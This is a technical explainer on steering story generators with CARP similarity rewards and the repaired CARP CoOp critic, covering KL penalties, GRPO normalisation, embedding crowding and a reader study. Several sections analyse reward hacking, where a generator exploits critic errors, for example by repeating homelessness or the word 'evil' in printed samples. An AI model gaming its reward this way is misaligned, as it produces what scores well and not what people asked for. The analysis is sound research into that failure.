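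If the runs with the plain score had the same target of 50 nats, β would have had to fall to 0.04 or below. A cosine can rise by at most 2, so at β = 0.2 the penalty for any shift of more than 10 nats would exceed the largest possible gain in reward. This limit doesn't apply to the repaired critic, whose reward is on a different scale.

Lowering β can make a rare feature of the generator's stories appear in almost all of them. Suppose one in 200 of the original generator's stories mentions a homeless person, and the mention adds 0.1 to the score. According to the formula for the optimal generator, the share of such stories would be 0.8% at β = 0.2, 43% at β = 0.02 and 99% at β = 0.01. A generator could write only such stories with a KL divergence from the original of log 200, or 5.3 nats, so a target of 50 nats would not prevent this.

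### Collapse and failure to learn

Castricato and colleagues reported both failures from preliminary experiments, without giving rates. The generator exploited the score and collapsed with some preferences, and failed to learn anything with others. The team attributed the difference to how sensitive CARP was to each preference. They also observed that many of CARP's scores fell in the middle of the range, which made it hard for PPO to distinguish better continuations from worse ones.

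The same loop can produce both failures because PPO's updates depend only on how rewards differ from their expected values. If a critic scores nearly all continuations alike, the advantages are small and mostly noise. If one recurring feature reliably raises the score, PPO keeps reinforcing it, whether or not the stories still fit the preference.

Exploitation can be hard to recognise in the text. It was easy to see when Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty in a test with an automatic sentiment reward, because the generator produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". But the samples that Castricato and colleagues printed for the plain critic mostly read as simple, if clumsy, stories, and the pattern only appears when one reads several together.

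The appendix contains ten such stories for the preference "good". Five mention homelessness, and four are mainly about it. These counts, like the others below, come from reading the printed samples and are not the paper's own. In two of the five, the main character helps a homeless man, which does make the character good. The other three have no such character. One mentions that some people donate money, but the homeless man in it ends up sitting miserably among trees. In another, a homeless man dies, and in the third, a narrator takes a dead dog to a homeless shelter. The theme appears even where a good deed is missing or incidental, as one would expect if the critic were rewarding the theme itself.

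Three of the five stories printed for "evil" use the word, nine times in all. One begins "This story was about an evil clown" and turns into an argument that evil people never get rewarded. Another is about a town that banished evil. Neither shows a character doing anything evil.

There is some evidence that the preference caused these patterns. None of the ten "neutral" stories from the plain critic mentions homelessness, and none of the stories printed for the repaired critic under "good" or "evil" uses the word "homeless" or "evil". If the printed stories were random draws and homelessness were equally common under "good" and "neutral", all five mentions would appear under "good" only about 1.6% of the time. However, this calculation overstates the evidence, because a reader who looks through enough samples will find some theme that repeats by chance.

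The printed samples show what exploiting CARP can look like, but they can't establish how often it happened. The team generated 20 stories per preference with each model, and whoever chose the ones to print may have picked typical or striking ones. Even if the choice was random, five out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%, and three out of five with anything from 15% to 95%. The team later repaired the critic and compared the two versions in a study with human readers.

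### Selecting with the same critic

The simplest alternative is to leave the generator unchanged and use CARP for best-of-n sampling. A new preference needs no training run, but each returned story requires generating n continuations and running the passage encoder n times. At n = 64, the 1.28 million records of the training run would be enough for 20,000 stories. Best-of-64 therefore takes less compute for someone who wants a few hundred stories for each of many preferences, while training takes less for someone who wants a million stories of one kind.

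Best-of-n also optimises less strongly against the critic. With 64 samples, the KL divergence from the reference model is at most 3.2 nats. Reaching 50 nats by selection alone would take roughly 10²² samples per story. KL divergence is only a rough basis for comparing the two methods, since they can reduce quality by different amounts at the same divergence.

Selection can still exploit an error if the generator produces text that triggers it often enough. In the earlier example, one story in 200 mentions a homeless person. If CARP always ranked such stories first, best-of-8 would return one about 4% of the time and best-of-64 about 27% of the time. Best-of-n can make any text at most n times as probable as before, so it will rarely select the very strange text in which some errors appear.

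Best-of-n would also avoid one cause of the failure to learn. It uses only the order of the scores, so it works just as well when they are close together, provided the order is right. If the order is mostly noise, the choice is close to random. Castricato and colleagues didn't include best-of-n with CARP in their comparisons, so their results don't show how well it would have worked.

### Changing the next-token probabilities

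Another option is to intervene while the generator is writing. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used a small language model to guide a larger one. They trained the small model on labelled text to write in two modes, one for the desired attribute and one for its opposite. At each step it predicts the next token in both modes. Bayes' rule then turns the two predictions into the probability that the text, with each possible next token added, has the desired attribute. The steered probability of a token is proportional to

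(the generator's own probability) × (the probability of the desired attribute)^ω,

where an ω above 1 strengthens the steering.

For example, suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and gives no hint of whether the tone is positive or negative. The small model gives "delicious" a probability of 0.40 in positive mode and 0.05 in negative mode, so the probability of a positive text after "delicious" is 0.40/0.45 = 0.89. For "cold" the two probabilities are 0.10 and 0.45, and for "served" they are both 0.50. Leaving aside GeDi's correction for text length, the results are:

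| Next token | Generator alone | Probability that the text is positive | Steered, ω = 1 | Steered, ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "delicious" | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| "cold" | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| "served" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

Comparing the two modes removes whatever they have in common. Krause and colleagues trained a small model on film reviews, and when it wrote text directly, it tended to turn any prompt into a film review. This didn't happen when they used it to guide a larger model, because words typical of all film reviews are about equally likely in both modes. GeDi also filters out the tokens least likely to fit the attribute.

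GeDi adds little time per story. GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds per token alone and 0.095 with GeDi, so a guided story takes about 1.6 times as long to generate as an ordinary one. PPLM, an earlier method that adjusts the generator's internal state up to ten times per token, took 3.116 seconds per token. GeDi needs a trained guide, but Krause and colleagues could train one in less than a day on a single GPU.

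CARP can't easily replace GeDi's small guide model. GeDi is fast because that model gives probabilities for every possible next token in two runs. CARP's encoder would have to process the whole text again for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Checking only the few most probable tokens would reduce the work, but CARP would still be scoring unfinished sentences.

After training on four topics, GeDi could steer towards new ones given only a keyword, so Castricato and colleagues' objection that such methods need labelled data for each attribute is only partly true of it. Lin and Riedl's Plug & Blend (2021) similarly uses a topic classifier to adjust a story generator's next-token probabilities. Neither result shows that a keyword would be enough for a preference such as a good-hearted protagonist.

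GeDi applies its guide at every token, and its formula has no penalty for the total distance from the original generator. In the soup example, steering with ω = 3 moves the next-token probabilities by 0.66 nats. Sixty such steps would add up to about 40 nats, close to the target in Castricato and colleagues' settings. The real total should be lower, because most tokens have little to do with tone. GeDi can therefore push a text towards its guide's errors too, but the generator's parameters stay fixed, so errors in one story don't carry over into the next.

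## Why similarity scores make unreliable rewards

CARP agreed with human readers more closely than its rivals did, but when it was used as a reward, the generator collapsed for some preferences and learned nothing for others. This is partly because CARP's scores differ little from one text to the next. The other causes are what embeddings represent and the kind of text a critic has to score during training.

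### Scores that barely differ

Reward variance measures how much the critic's scores differ across the texts the generator is likely to write. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent samples. Accuracy is the share of pairs the critic puts in the right order. Suppose one critic scores four equally likely continuations at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and another scores them at 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33. Both critics put the continuations in the same order, so they are equally accurate, but the first critic's reward variance is 400 times as large.

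Low variance slows reinforcement learning because it leaves the advantages small. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so it is about 7.4 times as long for the second critic as for the first, other things being equal. It holds for raising the gold score as well as the critic's own score.

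They tested this with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing critic as the gold score. They trained several weaker critics on different mixtures of the generator's own texts and texts from UltraFeedback, a public set of ranked answers. They made another critic by compressing the differences between gold scores while keeping their order. They put all the scores on a common scale, so the differences in variance below are not just due to different units.

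| Critic | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's texts | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the generator's texts | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Gold score | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compressed gold score | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The compressed gold score ranked every pair correctly, but training on it raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate critics. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, a trained critic worked better than the gold score. After one pass, the improvement in the gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with a critic's variance and −0.51 with its accuracy on UltraFeedback, though both figures come from a handful of critics. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where an inaccurate critic makes the gold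 score level off sooner and sometimes fall.

Variance also depends on the generator. Razin and colleagues proved that the same critic can train one generator well and another poorly. Castricato and colleagues' generator was trained on simple five-sentence stories about everyday events. If it almost never wrote anything that CARP scored highly for a given preference, its samples would all have received about the same reward, which may be why it learned nothing for some preferences.

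### What rescaling does to small differences

Multiplying the second critic's scores by 20 would give them the same variance as the first critic's scores in the example. But it would also multiply the second critic's errors by 20. With β unchanged, it would have the same effect on the optimal generator as dividing β by 20.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, rescales scores automatically. It samples a group of texts for the same prompt and gives each one the advantage

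Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

The table applies this to two invented groups of four continuations.

| Score in group A | Score in group B | A minus its average | B minus its average | GRPO advantage in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.310 | −0.20 | −0.002 | −0.93 |
| 0.30 | 0.311 | −0.10 | −0.001 | −0.46 |
| 0.40 | 0.312 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.315 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 1.39 |

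The differences in group A are 100 times as large as those in group B, but the two groups affect the generator equally strongly. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an extreme case where seven of eight answers have the same reward and the eighth scores slightly higher. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, however small the gap. A program that marked one answer correct and seven wrong would produce the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two samples, the advantages depend only on which one scored higher.

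Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, as GRPO does, is useful if small differences in reward are meaningful and harmful if they are mostly noise. CARP always gives the same text the same score, so noise here means differences unrelated to the preference, such as the effect of a character's name or a comma. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.20 within a group, noise accounts for 1% of the variance in the rewards. If that standard deviation is only 0.01, noise accounts for 80%. Without the division, the second group's advantages would be about a ninth the size of the first group's, but GRPO makes them equally large.

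*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum squared error in GRPO's estimate of the best direction for the whole update is inversely proportional to the reward variance. If one prompt has a hundredth of another's reward variance and the same noise, its minimum squared error is 100 times as large.

One solution is to leave out the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* reports that this improved results when rewards were continuous and noisy, but made little difference in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO also omits it, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). Another solution is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that groups with nearly equal scores have little influence. Either change would stop CARP's smallest differences from dominating,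 but the generator would again learn little from prompts on which CARP's scores barely differ.

### Crowded embeddings

Scores may be closely spaced because the embeddings themselves lie close together. Two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the size of CARP's embeddings, usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Language models don't spread texts out this evenly. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured 19 encoders and found that random pairs of sentences had an average cosine of 0.996 in GPT-2. One of the 768 coordinates in GPT-2's embeddings held 41% of the variance.

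When embeddings crowd around one direction, their similarity scores fall within a narrower range. Suppose 90% of the squared length of every embedding lies along a shared direction, and the remaining 10% depends on the text. If the text-specific parts of two embeddings have a cosine of c, the full embeddings have a cosine of 0.9 + 0.1c. Two passages that would otherwise score 0.2 and 0.6 then score 0.92 and 0.96. Their order is unchanged, but the difference is a tenth as large and the reward variance is a hundredth as large.

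CARP may have less of this problem than GPT-2. Its encoders started as RoBERTa, whose embeddings were crowded in Parupudi's tests, but contrastive training usually spreads embeddings out. On the ten well-spread encoders, the best of 18 other simple measures improved on cosine's correlation with human judgements by only 0.001 on average. However, one encoder stayed crowded despite contrastive training, so CARP's training method alone doesn't show that its embeddings are well spread.

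Even when embeddings are well spread out, some texts can lie fairly close to all the others. Researchers call these texts hubs. A passage's average score over many preferences depends on how closely its embedding points towards the average of the preferences' embeddings, so a passage near that average tends to score highly for "sad", "funny" and "exciting" alike. A generator rewarded for sadness could therefore raise its score by moving towards a hub, without making its stories any sadder.

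CARP's training discourages hubs, which are passages close to every critique, among the passages in its data. Each passage in a batch matches only one of the 2,048 critiques, and the loss lowers its similarity to the other 2,047. Text that the generator produces later gets no such correction.

### Why 0.4 can mean different things

The same cosine can also mean different things for different encoders and preferences. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) reports that E5, a popular encoder, gives 82.6% of the sentence pairs in a standard similarity test a cosine of at least 0.8, a score that would be exceptional for another encoder.

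With a single encoder, the range of scores still depends on how common a comment is. For a perfect critic, exp(t·s) is proportional to p(c | passage)/p(c), where t is the learned temperature and s the similarity. Since p(c | passage) can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1/p(c). The maximum is 50 for a comment that readers make about one passage in 50, and 5,000 for one they make about one passage in 5,000. With t = 20, scores can rise above the neutral level by at most 0.20 for the common comment and 0.43 for the rare one. At β = 0.05, the optimal generator could make a text up to 50 times as probable, relative to a neutral text, when rewarded for the common comment, and up to 5,000 times when rewarded for the rare one. An experimenter who uses one β for every preference therefore steers the generator much harder towards some preferences than others.

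The wording of a preference may also affect its scores. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosine understates the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements. They studied single words in BERT, so this only suggests that two phrasings of the same preference might have different typical scores.

A more radical objection is that cosine scores can be arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studied simple recommendation models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings. For some of these models, shrinking a coordinate in every item embedding and stretching it by the same factor in every user embedding doesn't change any prediction, but it can change the cosines between items. For example, the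 items (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Dividing their second coordinates by 10 gives (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which have a cosine of 0.98. Multiplying the second coordinate of every user embedding by 10 keeps every user-item dot product the same.

This objection hardly applies to CARP, because CARP was trained on the cosine. Steck and colleagues recommend this approach, and *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that it removes the ambiguity completely. CARP's scores are therefore well defined, even if they don't measure what one wants.

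### How much one embedding can hold

CARP represents a whole passage by one embedding, whichever preference it will later be compared with. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that this limits what similarity scores can express. Suppose some query should be able to pick out any chosen k of n documents, with every chosen document scoring at least 2γ higher than the rest. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

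d ≥ log(number of possible sets of k documents) / log(1 + 1/γ).

This limit does not seriously constrain steering. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 continuations out of 64, but with γ = 0.1 the formula requires only 10 dimensions, and CARP has 2,048.

But trained encoders do much worse than the formula allows. Weller and colleagues wrote short documents describing what people like and asked simple questions, such as who likes a particular food, each with two correct documents. With 50,000 documents, leading embedding models struggled to rank even 20% of the correct ones in their top 100. In a version with only 46 documents, the best models ranked less than 60% of the correct ones in their top two, although 12 dimensions are enough to represent all the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the questions and documents together, answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

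The test is artificial, and fiction critics don't usually have to retrieve exact facts. But it suggests that a single embedding can lose details even when it has plenty of room for them. This would matter most for preferences that combine several conditions, such as "sad, but with a hopeful ending and no deaths".

### Negation and who did what to whom

A small change can reverse a story's meaning. "The knight spared the thief" and "The thief spared the knight" contain the same words, but only the first shows a merciful knight. A critic that mainly responds to which words are present would give them similar scores.

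In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) separated the effects of wording and meaning by comparing pairs of texts that differed in one, the other or both. Frias measured how often pairs that matched in wording or meaning had a higher cosine similarity than pairs that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across nine encoder configurations, the score was 0.975 to 1.000 for similar wording but only 0.440 to 0.815 for the same meaning. In one example, changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" produced a text whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.96.

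The main reason is that people usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same amount of word overlap, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90. He had only ten pairs for each combination of wording and meaning, but that is enough to show that encoders differ a lot and that the better ones are sensitive to negation.

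Other tests suggest that negation isn't the hardest case. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) tested whether an encoder places a sentence closer to its translation than it places an altered version of that sentence. Encoders handled added negations best. They made more mistakes when the alteration swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its opposite, or replaced it with a more general term. Accuracy also fell by about 16% from single sentences to paragraphs, even though only one sentence in each paragraph had changed. These averages cover many languages, including rare ones, so results for English alone may be better. The effect of length is still a concern for CARP, whose passages are often several sentences long.

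Two passages with similar embeddings can get different scores for the same preference. At a cosine of 0.96, the difference between two embeddings of length 1 has a length of 0.28. The score would change by 0.28 if this difference pointed along the preference embedding, but typically by about 0.006 if it pointed in a random direction among 2,048 dimensions. For the score to reflect the reversal, the critic therefore has to represent it in a direction that affects the score.

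Research on images suggests that encoders handle negation poorly. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" to a description moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. It concludes that the embeddings contain information about negation that a plain similarity score fails to use. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found a weaker trace of negation in models that match text with audio. In one of them, negating a sound moved the embedding only 12% as far as replacing it with a different sound. None of these studies tested CARP, but they all examined the same kind of score.

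### Sad, about sadness, or well written

A story can be about sadness without being sad, and it can be sad without being well written. Three invented sentences show the difference.

| Sentence | About sadness | Sad | Well written |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The leaflet listed five common causes of sadness." | Yes | No | Adequately |
| "He laid two places for dinner, then put one back." | No | Yes | Yes |
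| "Sad Tom was so sad that he cried sad tears." | Yes | Hardly | No |

A critic that matches words would score the first and third sentences higher. CARP could do better because its training data consists of readers' reactions. If readers write "this is so sad" about scenes like the second, the critic can learn the connection even though the scene never mentions sadness. How well it learns this depends on how often such comments occur in the data.

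Castricato and colleagues say that the Story-Critique Dataset has no critiques of characters' moral attributes. A critic asked to score "good" therefore has to rely on loosely related associations, and the homelessness theme in the printed stories may have come from one of them. In preliminary experiments, they also noticed that the model often confused extreme violence with humour.

Topics and qualities also go together in stories, which makes them hard to separate. Castricato and colleagues observed that stories with good characters often centred on family, and stories with bad ones often involved accidents. They tested moral labels separately from topic labels so that participants wouldn't have to choose between "good" and "family" for the same story. Separating the labels made the study fairer, but it couldn't show whether the critic had learned to recognise goodness or only the topics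 that accompany it.

The study also did not measure quality. Its participants chose the label that best described each story, so a clumsy story that kept naming its theme could do as well as a subtle one. The similarity score does not measure quality either. Unless the stated preference is about good writing, only the KL penalty helps keep the generator's writing from getting worse.

### Scoring text from a different source

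CARP learned from human-written prose and comments, but as a reward it has to score a machine's stories. This difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. The shift exists before steering begins, because the generator's simple five-sentence stories differ from the creative writing in CARP's training data. It can grow during training as the generator moves towards whatever CARP scores highly.

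The critics that Razin and colleagues trained show how large the initial effect can be. The one trained only on UltraFeedback had an accuracy of 0.762 on texts from that source but 0.587 on the generator's own texts, when guessing would score 0.5. Part of the drop may be because samples from one generator tend to resemble each other, which makes them harder to compare. Even the critic trained on the generator's own texts reached only 0.660 on them. But in these experiments, critics that did well on UltraFeedback and badly on the generator's texts worked poorly as training rewards and tended to cause reward gaming.

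A change of author alone can make a similarity check unreliable. Frias tried to fix one such check by accounting for word overlap. The revised check had a balanced accuracy of 0.750 on one test corpus, but only 0.533, close to chance, on another written in a separate session without sight of the first. The corpora were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but testing on the first corpus alone would have made the fix look successful.

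### Why these faults matter more under optimisation

Many of these faults do little harm when a critic ranks ordinary human writing. Authors rarely submit two stories that differ only in a "not" or in who rescued whom. Stories about funerals are usually sad, so a critic that scores topic instead of mood will still be right most of the time. Razin and colleagues proved that a critic with perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-n, however low its variance, so closely spaced scores do no harm there either.

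But a ranking test measures average performance on the texts that people happened to write, whereas optimisation changes which texts occur. Suppose one text in 10,000 contains a feature that raises its score by 0.3 without making it better. A test with 1,000 pairs of random texts has about an 82% chance of containing no example of the feature. On average, the feature could change the result for only about one pair in 5,000, so the critic's measured accuracy would barely change.

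Suppose a generator that initially produces the feature equally rarely now maximises the same score, and all other texts score alike. As with the mentions of homelessness, the outcome depends on β. The optimal generator would use the feature in about 0.04% of its texts at β = 0.2 but in 99.7% at β = 0.02, even though the critic's error is the same size in both cases.

Reinforcement learning also relies on comparisons that are difficult for a similarity score. The continuations come from one generator, so many of them share the same style and subject, and the differences that matter may be small, such as who helps whom. If those differences hardly affect the critic's score, the generator learns from whatever else does, such as a favoured topic or word. It can then raise its score by repeating a feature that is harmless when it appears occasionally, without producing text that no human would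 write.

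## Sharpening the critic with discrete labels and learned prompts

The plain CARP score proved too narrow for some preferences and too easy to exploit for others, so Castricato and colleagues built a revised critic called CARP CoOp. It estimates which of a few fixed labels, such as "fighting" or "family", best fits a passage, instead of comparing the passage with a sentence. The reward depends on the probability of the wanted label.

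### Finding labels in the critiques

The Story-Critique Dataset has no categories, so the team had to extract them from the critiques. Because critiques about similar things should have similar embeddings, the team looked for clusters among the embeddings. They used HDBSCAN, which finds regions where the points are dense and treats the rest as noise. HDBSCAN works best in few dimensions, but CARP's embeddings have 2,048, so they first applied UMAP, which lays the points out on a flat map and keeps near neighbours together as far as possible.

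HDBSCAN found 91 clusters but left about half of the critiques unclustered. The team had chosen two dimensions because other choices left even more unclustered.

To name the clusters, the team sampled several critiques from each one and labelled them by hand. They discarded ambiguous clusters and merged those with the same theme, such as two about humour. Some of the 54 published labels describe how a story is written, such as "info-dump" or "abrupt transition", but many only name a subject, such as horses, drinks or trains.

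For each cluster kept, the team averaged the critiques' embeddings in the original 2,048 dimensions and rescaled the average to length 1 to get the cluster's centroid. A critique's cosine similarity to the centroid shows how well the critique fits the cluster. The nearest centroid can be the wrong one, because a critique at the end of a long cluster may lie closer to the middle of another. To reduce such errors, the team dropped critiques whose similarity to the centroids was less than twice the dataset's average.

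The final critic uses six labels that are far apart in meaning and in the embedding space: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting. Each passage got the label of the centroid closest to its reader's critique. These automatic labels are called pseudo-labels. The team selected 1,000 passages per label, which together made up about 0.4% of the dataset. With unequal numbers, the critic overfitted to the common labels and gave weak signals for the rare ones.

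The critic has to predict each label from the passage alone, but the label comes from a reader's critique of that passage, so training does use human reactions. However, CARP's own embeddings define the categories. If they place two kinds of critique too close together, the pseudo-labels will mix them up too.

### Replacing the sentence with a learned prompt

The critique encoder still needs an input to represent a label such as "fighting". This could be a handwritten sentence, but *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, the 2021 paper that introduced Context Optimization (CoOp), found that a slight change in wording could greatly affect CLIP's accuracy. An encoder converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. CoOp learns these numbers directly instead of using words, and keeps the pretrained model fixed.

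In CARP CoOp, each label's prompt consists of a vector for that label with learned vectors on both sides, which all labels share. Training starts from the trained CARP model with its embedding layers frozen, and adjusts the prompt so that the right label becomes more probable for each passage. Because many stories fit several labels, the target can be a mixture, such as 70% fighting and 30% accidents.

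The learned prompt is harder to inspect than a sentence. Anyone can tell from "this is really exciting" what the critic is meant to score, but *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) points out that we can't directly observe how a learned prompt's meaning has changed.

The team trained a separate version of the critic to distinguish good, neutral and evil characters, which the Story-Critique Dataset doesn't cover. They started from Moral Stories, a collection of 12,000 short narratives that each contain a moral action, an immoral action and the consequences of both. They prompted GPT-J to write story segments from pieces of these narratives, then to classify the main character's behaviour. This produced 17,157 labelled segments, though about 1,000 per label were enough for training. The critic therefore learned from GPT-J's classifications of good and evil. GPT-J had agreed poorly with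 human readers when it judged stories against nine reviews, but three moral classes are probably easier to tell apart.

### Why competing labels sharpen the signal

Write sₖ for the passage's cosine with label k. A softmax turns the cosines into probabilities in the same way as CARP's training loss:

pₖ = exp(t·sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(t·sⱼ).

Suppose the cosines with three labels are 0.31, 0.29 and 0.28. With t = 1, the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, which are almost useless as a signal. With t = 100, the highest value CLIP's training allows, the exponents are 31, 29 and 28, and the probabilities become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

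Gaps this small occur in practice. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compared CLIP's scores for accurate and altered captions of 22,000 images. The median was 0.303 for the accurate captions and 0.294 for the altered ones. For two captions with these scores, a softmax with t = 100 gives probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. But in 43% of the pairs, the alteration came after the 77 tokens that CLIP can process, so both captions had the same score and a softmax would give them equal probabilities whatever the value of t.

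Multiplying by t enlarges errors as well, and on its own it would be no different from lowering β. Taking the logarithm shows what else the softmax does:

log pₖ = t·sₖ − log Σⱼ exp(t·sⱼ).

The second term subtracts what the passage's scores have in common. The table shows this for five invented passages with "fighting" as the wanted label. The plain critic's reward would be the number in the "Fighting" column.

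| Passage | Fighting | Accidents | Family | Probability of "fighting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavern brawl | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Passage close to every label | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Car crash | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Duel | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Recipe | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

The second passage is a hub, which the plain critic would rank first. The softmax gives it no advantage over the brawl, because the hub's scores for all three labels are higher by the same amount. The softmax also easily separates the car crash from the duel, which the plain critic can't do.

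Castricato and colleagues based the reward on the log-likelihood of the wanted label. If the reward is log pₖ, the formula for the optimal generator becomes

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × pₖ(y)^(1/β) / Z.

This has the same form as GeDi's rule, with 1/β in place of ω, but it applies to whole texts instead of single tokens. At β = 0.2, it raises the probability to the fifth power, which favours the duel over the car crash by a factor of about 3.7 million. The reward also has a ceiling, so making the fight more extreme eventually adds little. Once a passage has a probability of 0.98, making "fighting" certain would increase its factor by only about 13%.

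The recipe has almost nothing to do with fighting, but it scores higher than the brawl because it has even less to do with the other labels. The method has this weakness because the probabilities must add up to 1 and there is no option for "none of these". A passage can therefore score well on one label because it fits the other labels even worse.

### The price of a fixed set

CARP's main attraction was that a new preference needed only a new sentence. With CARP CoOp, each new preference needs a new label, around 1,000 examples and another round of critic training before the generator can be trained. Pseudo-labels can supply these examples only if reviewers wrote about the subject often enough for their comments to form a cluster.

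Learned prompts also transfer poorly. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that the context CoOp learned for some image classes did not generalise to other classes in the same dataset. It adds a small network that adapts the prompt to each image. According to *MSGCoOp* (2025), this helps with new classes but takes more computation.

However, a softmax doesn't require learned labels. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents on written goals in a simulated house and on an emulated phone. CLIP compared each image with the current goal and several other goals, and the agent earned a reward of 1 if the softmax probability of the current goal passed a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The agents' true success rose with CLIP's reward, and the team saw no reward gaming within their training budget.

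*CURVE* (2025), which trains a program to improve photographs, compares "a good photo of" the object in the image with a fixed description of a bad photo. *S²COPE* (2026) gives a description a high reward only if it fits its own image better than the other images in the batch. The original CARP could similarly score a story against "this is so sad" and several written alternatives. Users could still write new preferences, but the result would depend on the choice of alternatives.

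Castricato and colleagues compared the plain cosine only with the complete repair, so their results can't separate the effect of the softmax from that of the learned prompt or the filtered training data.

### Testing whether readers recognise the preference

The team tested four ways of steering a generator. Three used GPT-2: one guided by GeDi, one trained with plain CARP and one trained with CARP CoOp. The fourth used GPT-NeoX-20B, a model more than 20 times as large, which received the preference and an opening sentence in its prompt. The team applied each method to nine preferences (six topics and three character alignments), making 36 generators.

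Twenty-five people recruited online each read 44 segments drawn at random from all the generators. They chose the best label for each segment, either from the topics or from good, neutral and evil. The table shows the share of answers that matched the label used to generate the segment.

| Generator | Topic recognised | Character alignment recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 guided by GeDi | 0.371 | 0.561 |
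| GPT-NeoX-20B, prompted | 0.489 | 0.460 |
| GPT-2 trained with plain CARP | 0.533 | 0.506 |
| GPT-2 trained with CARP CoOp | 0.615 | 0.675 |
| Random choice among six topics or three alignments | 0.167 | 0.333 |

CARP CoOp did best on both tasks, but the study was small. Each topic figure rests on roughly 180 of the 1,100 answers, and each alignment figure on roughly 90. If the answers were independent, CARP CoOp's lead over plain CARP would be 1.6 standard errors for topics and 2.4 for alignment, so the evidence that it improves on plain CARP is stronger for alignment. Plain CARP's lead over GPT-NeoX-20B on topics is less than one standard error.

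The paper's chart of individual topics also includes romance and horror, which had no repaired critic, so the topic averages may not cover the same labels for every generator. The six topics were also a favourable choice, because Castricato and colleagues picked the best-separated clusters. They describe the results as an upper bound of sorts. They expect that training on all 91 clusters would rarely make the critic worse, but it might not improve it.

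According to the abstract, people preferred the resulting story generator to the much larger model. But participants only identified which preference a story reflected, and never judged which story was better. The result is also weak evidence about prompting current models, because the larger model, GPT-NeoX-20B, often failed to treat its prompt as an instruction. In one "neutral" sample, it turned the story into a multiple-choice reading test.

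### What the repaired critic rewarded

One "imagery" sample describes a creature "putrefying everything around it to a damnable criseness" and mentions tentacles, hooked fingers and a "palpifer-like body". A reader choosing among six topics would easily select imagery, even though the passage hardly makes sense. Castricato and colleagues regard the more complex language of their trained generators as an improvement on the simple stories they started from, but this sample shows that more complex language can also be less meaningful. Average agreement among readers was 0.58 for imagery, compared with about 0.75 for other preferences.

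The "fighting" samples are easier to follow but repetitive. "Punched" appears in five of the eight printed CARP CoOp samples and one of the eight plain CARP samples. The other three CARP CoOp samples all contain "swung", including one of people swinging an axe at a tree. If the two generators used "punched" equally often, CARP CoOp would lead by at least this much in about 6% of random draws.

However, most of these samples show a fight, while several from the plain critic are about cars or police chases. The repair seems to have made the topic clearer and the stories more alike. The reward only requires the label to score higher than five others, so it doesn't encourage the generator to vary how it shows a fight.

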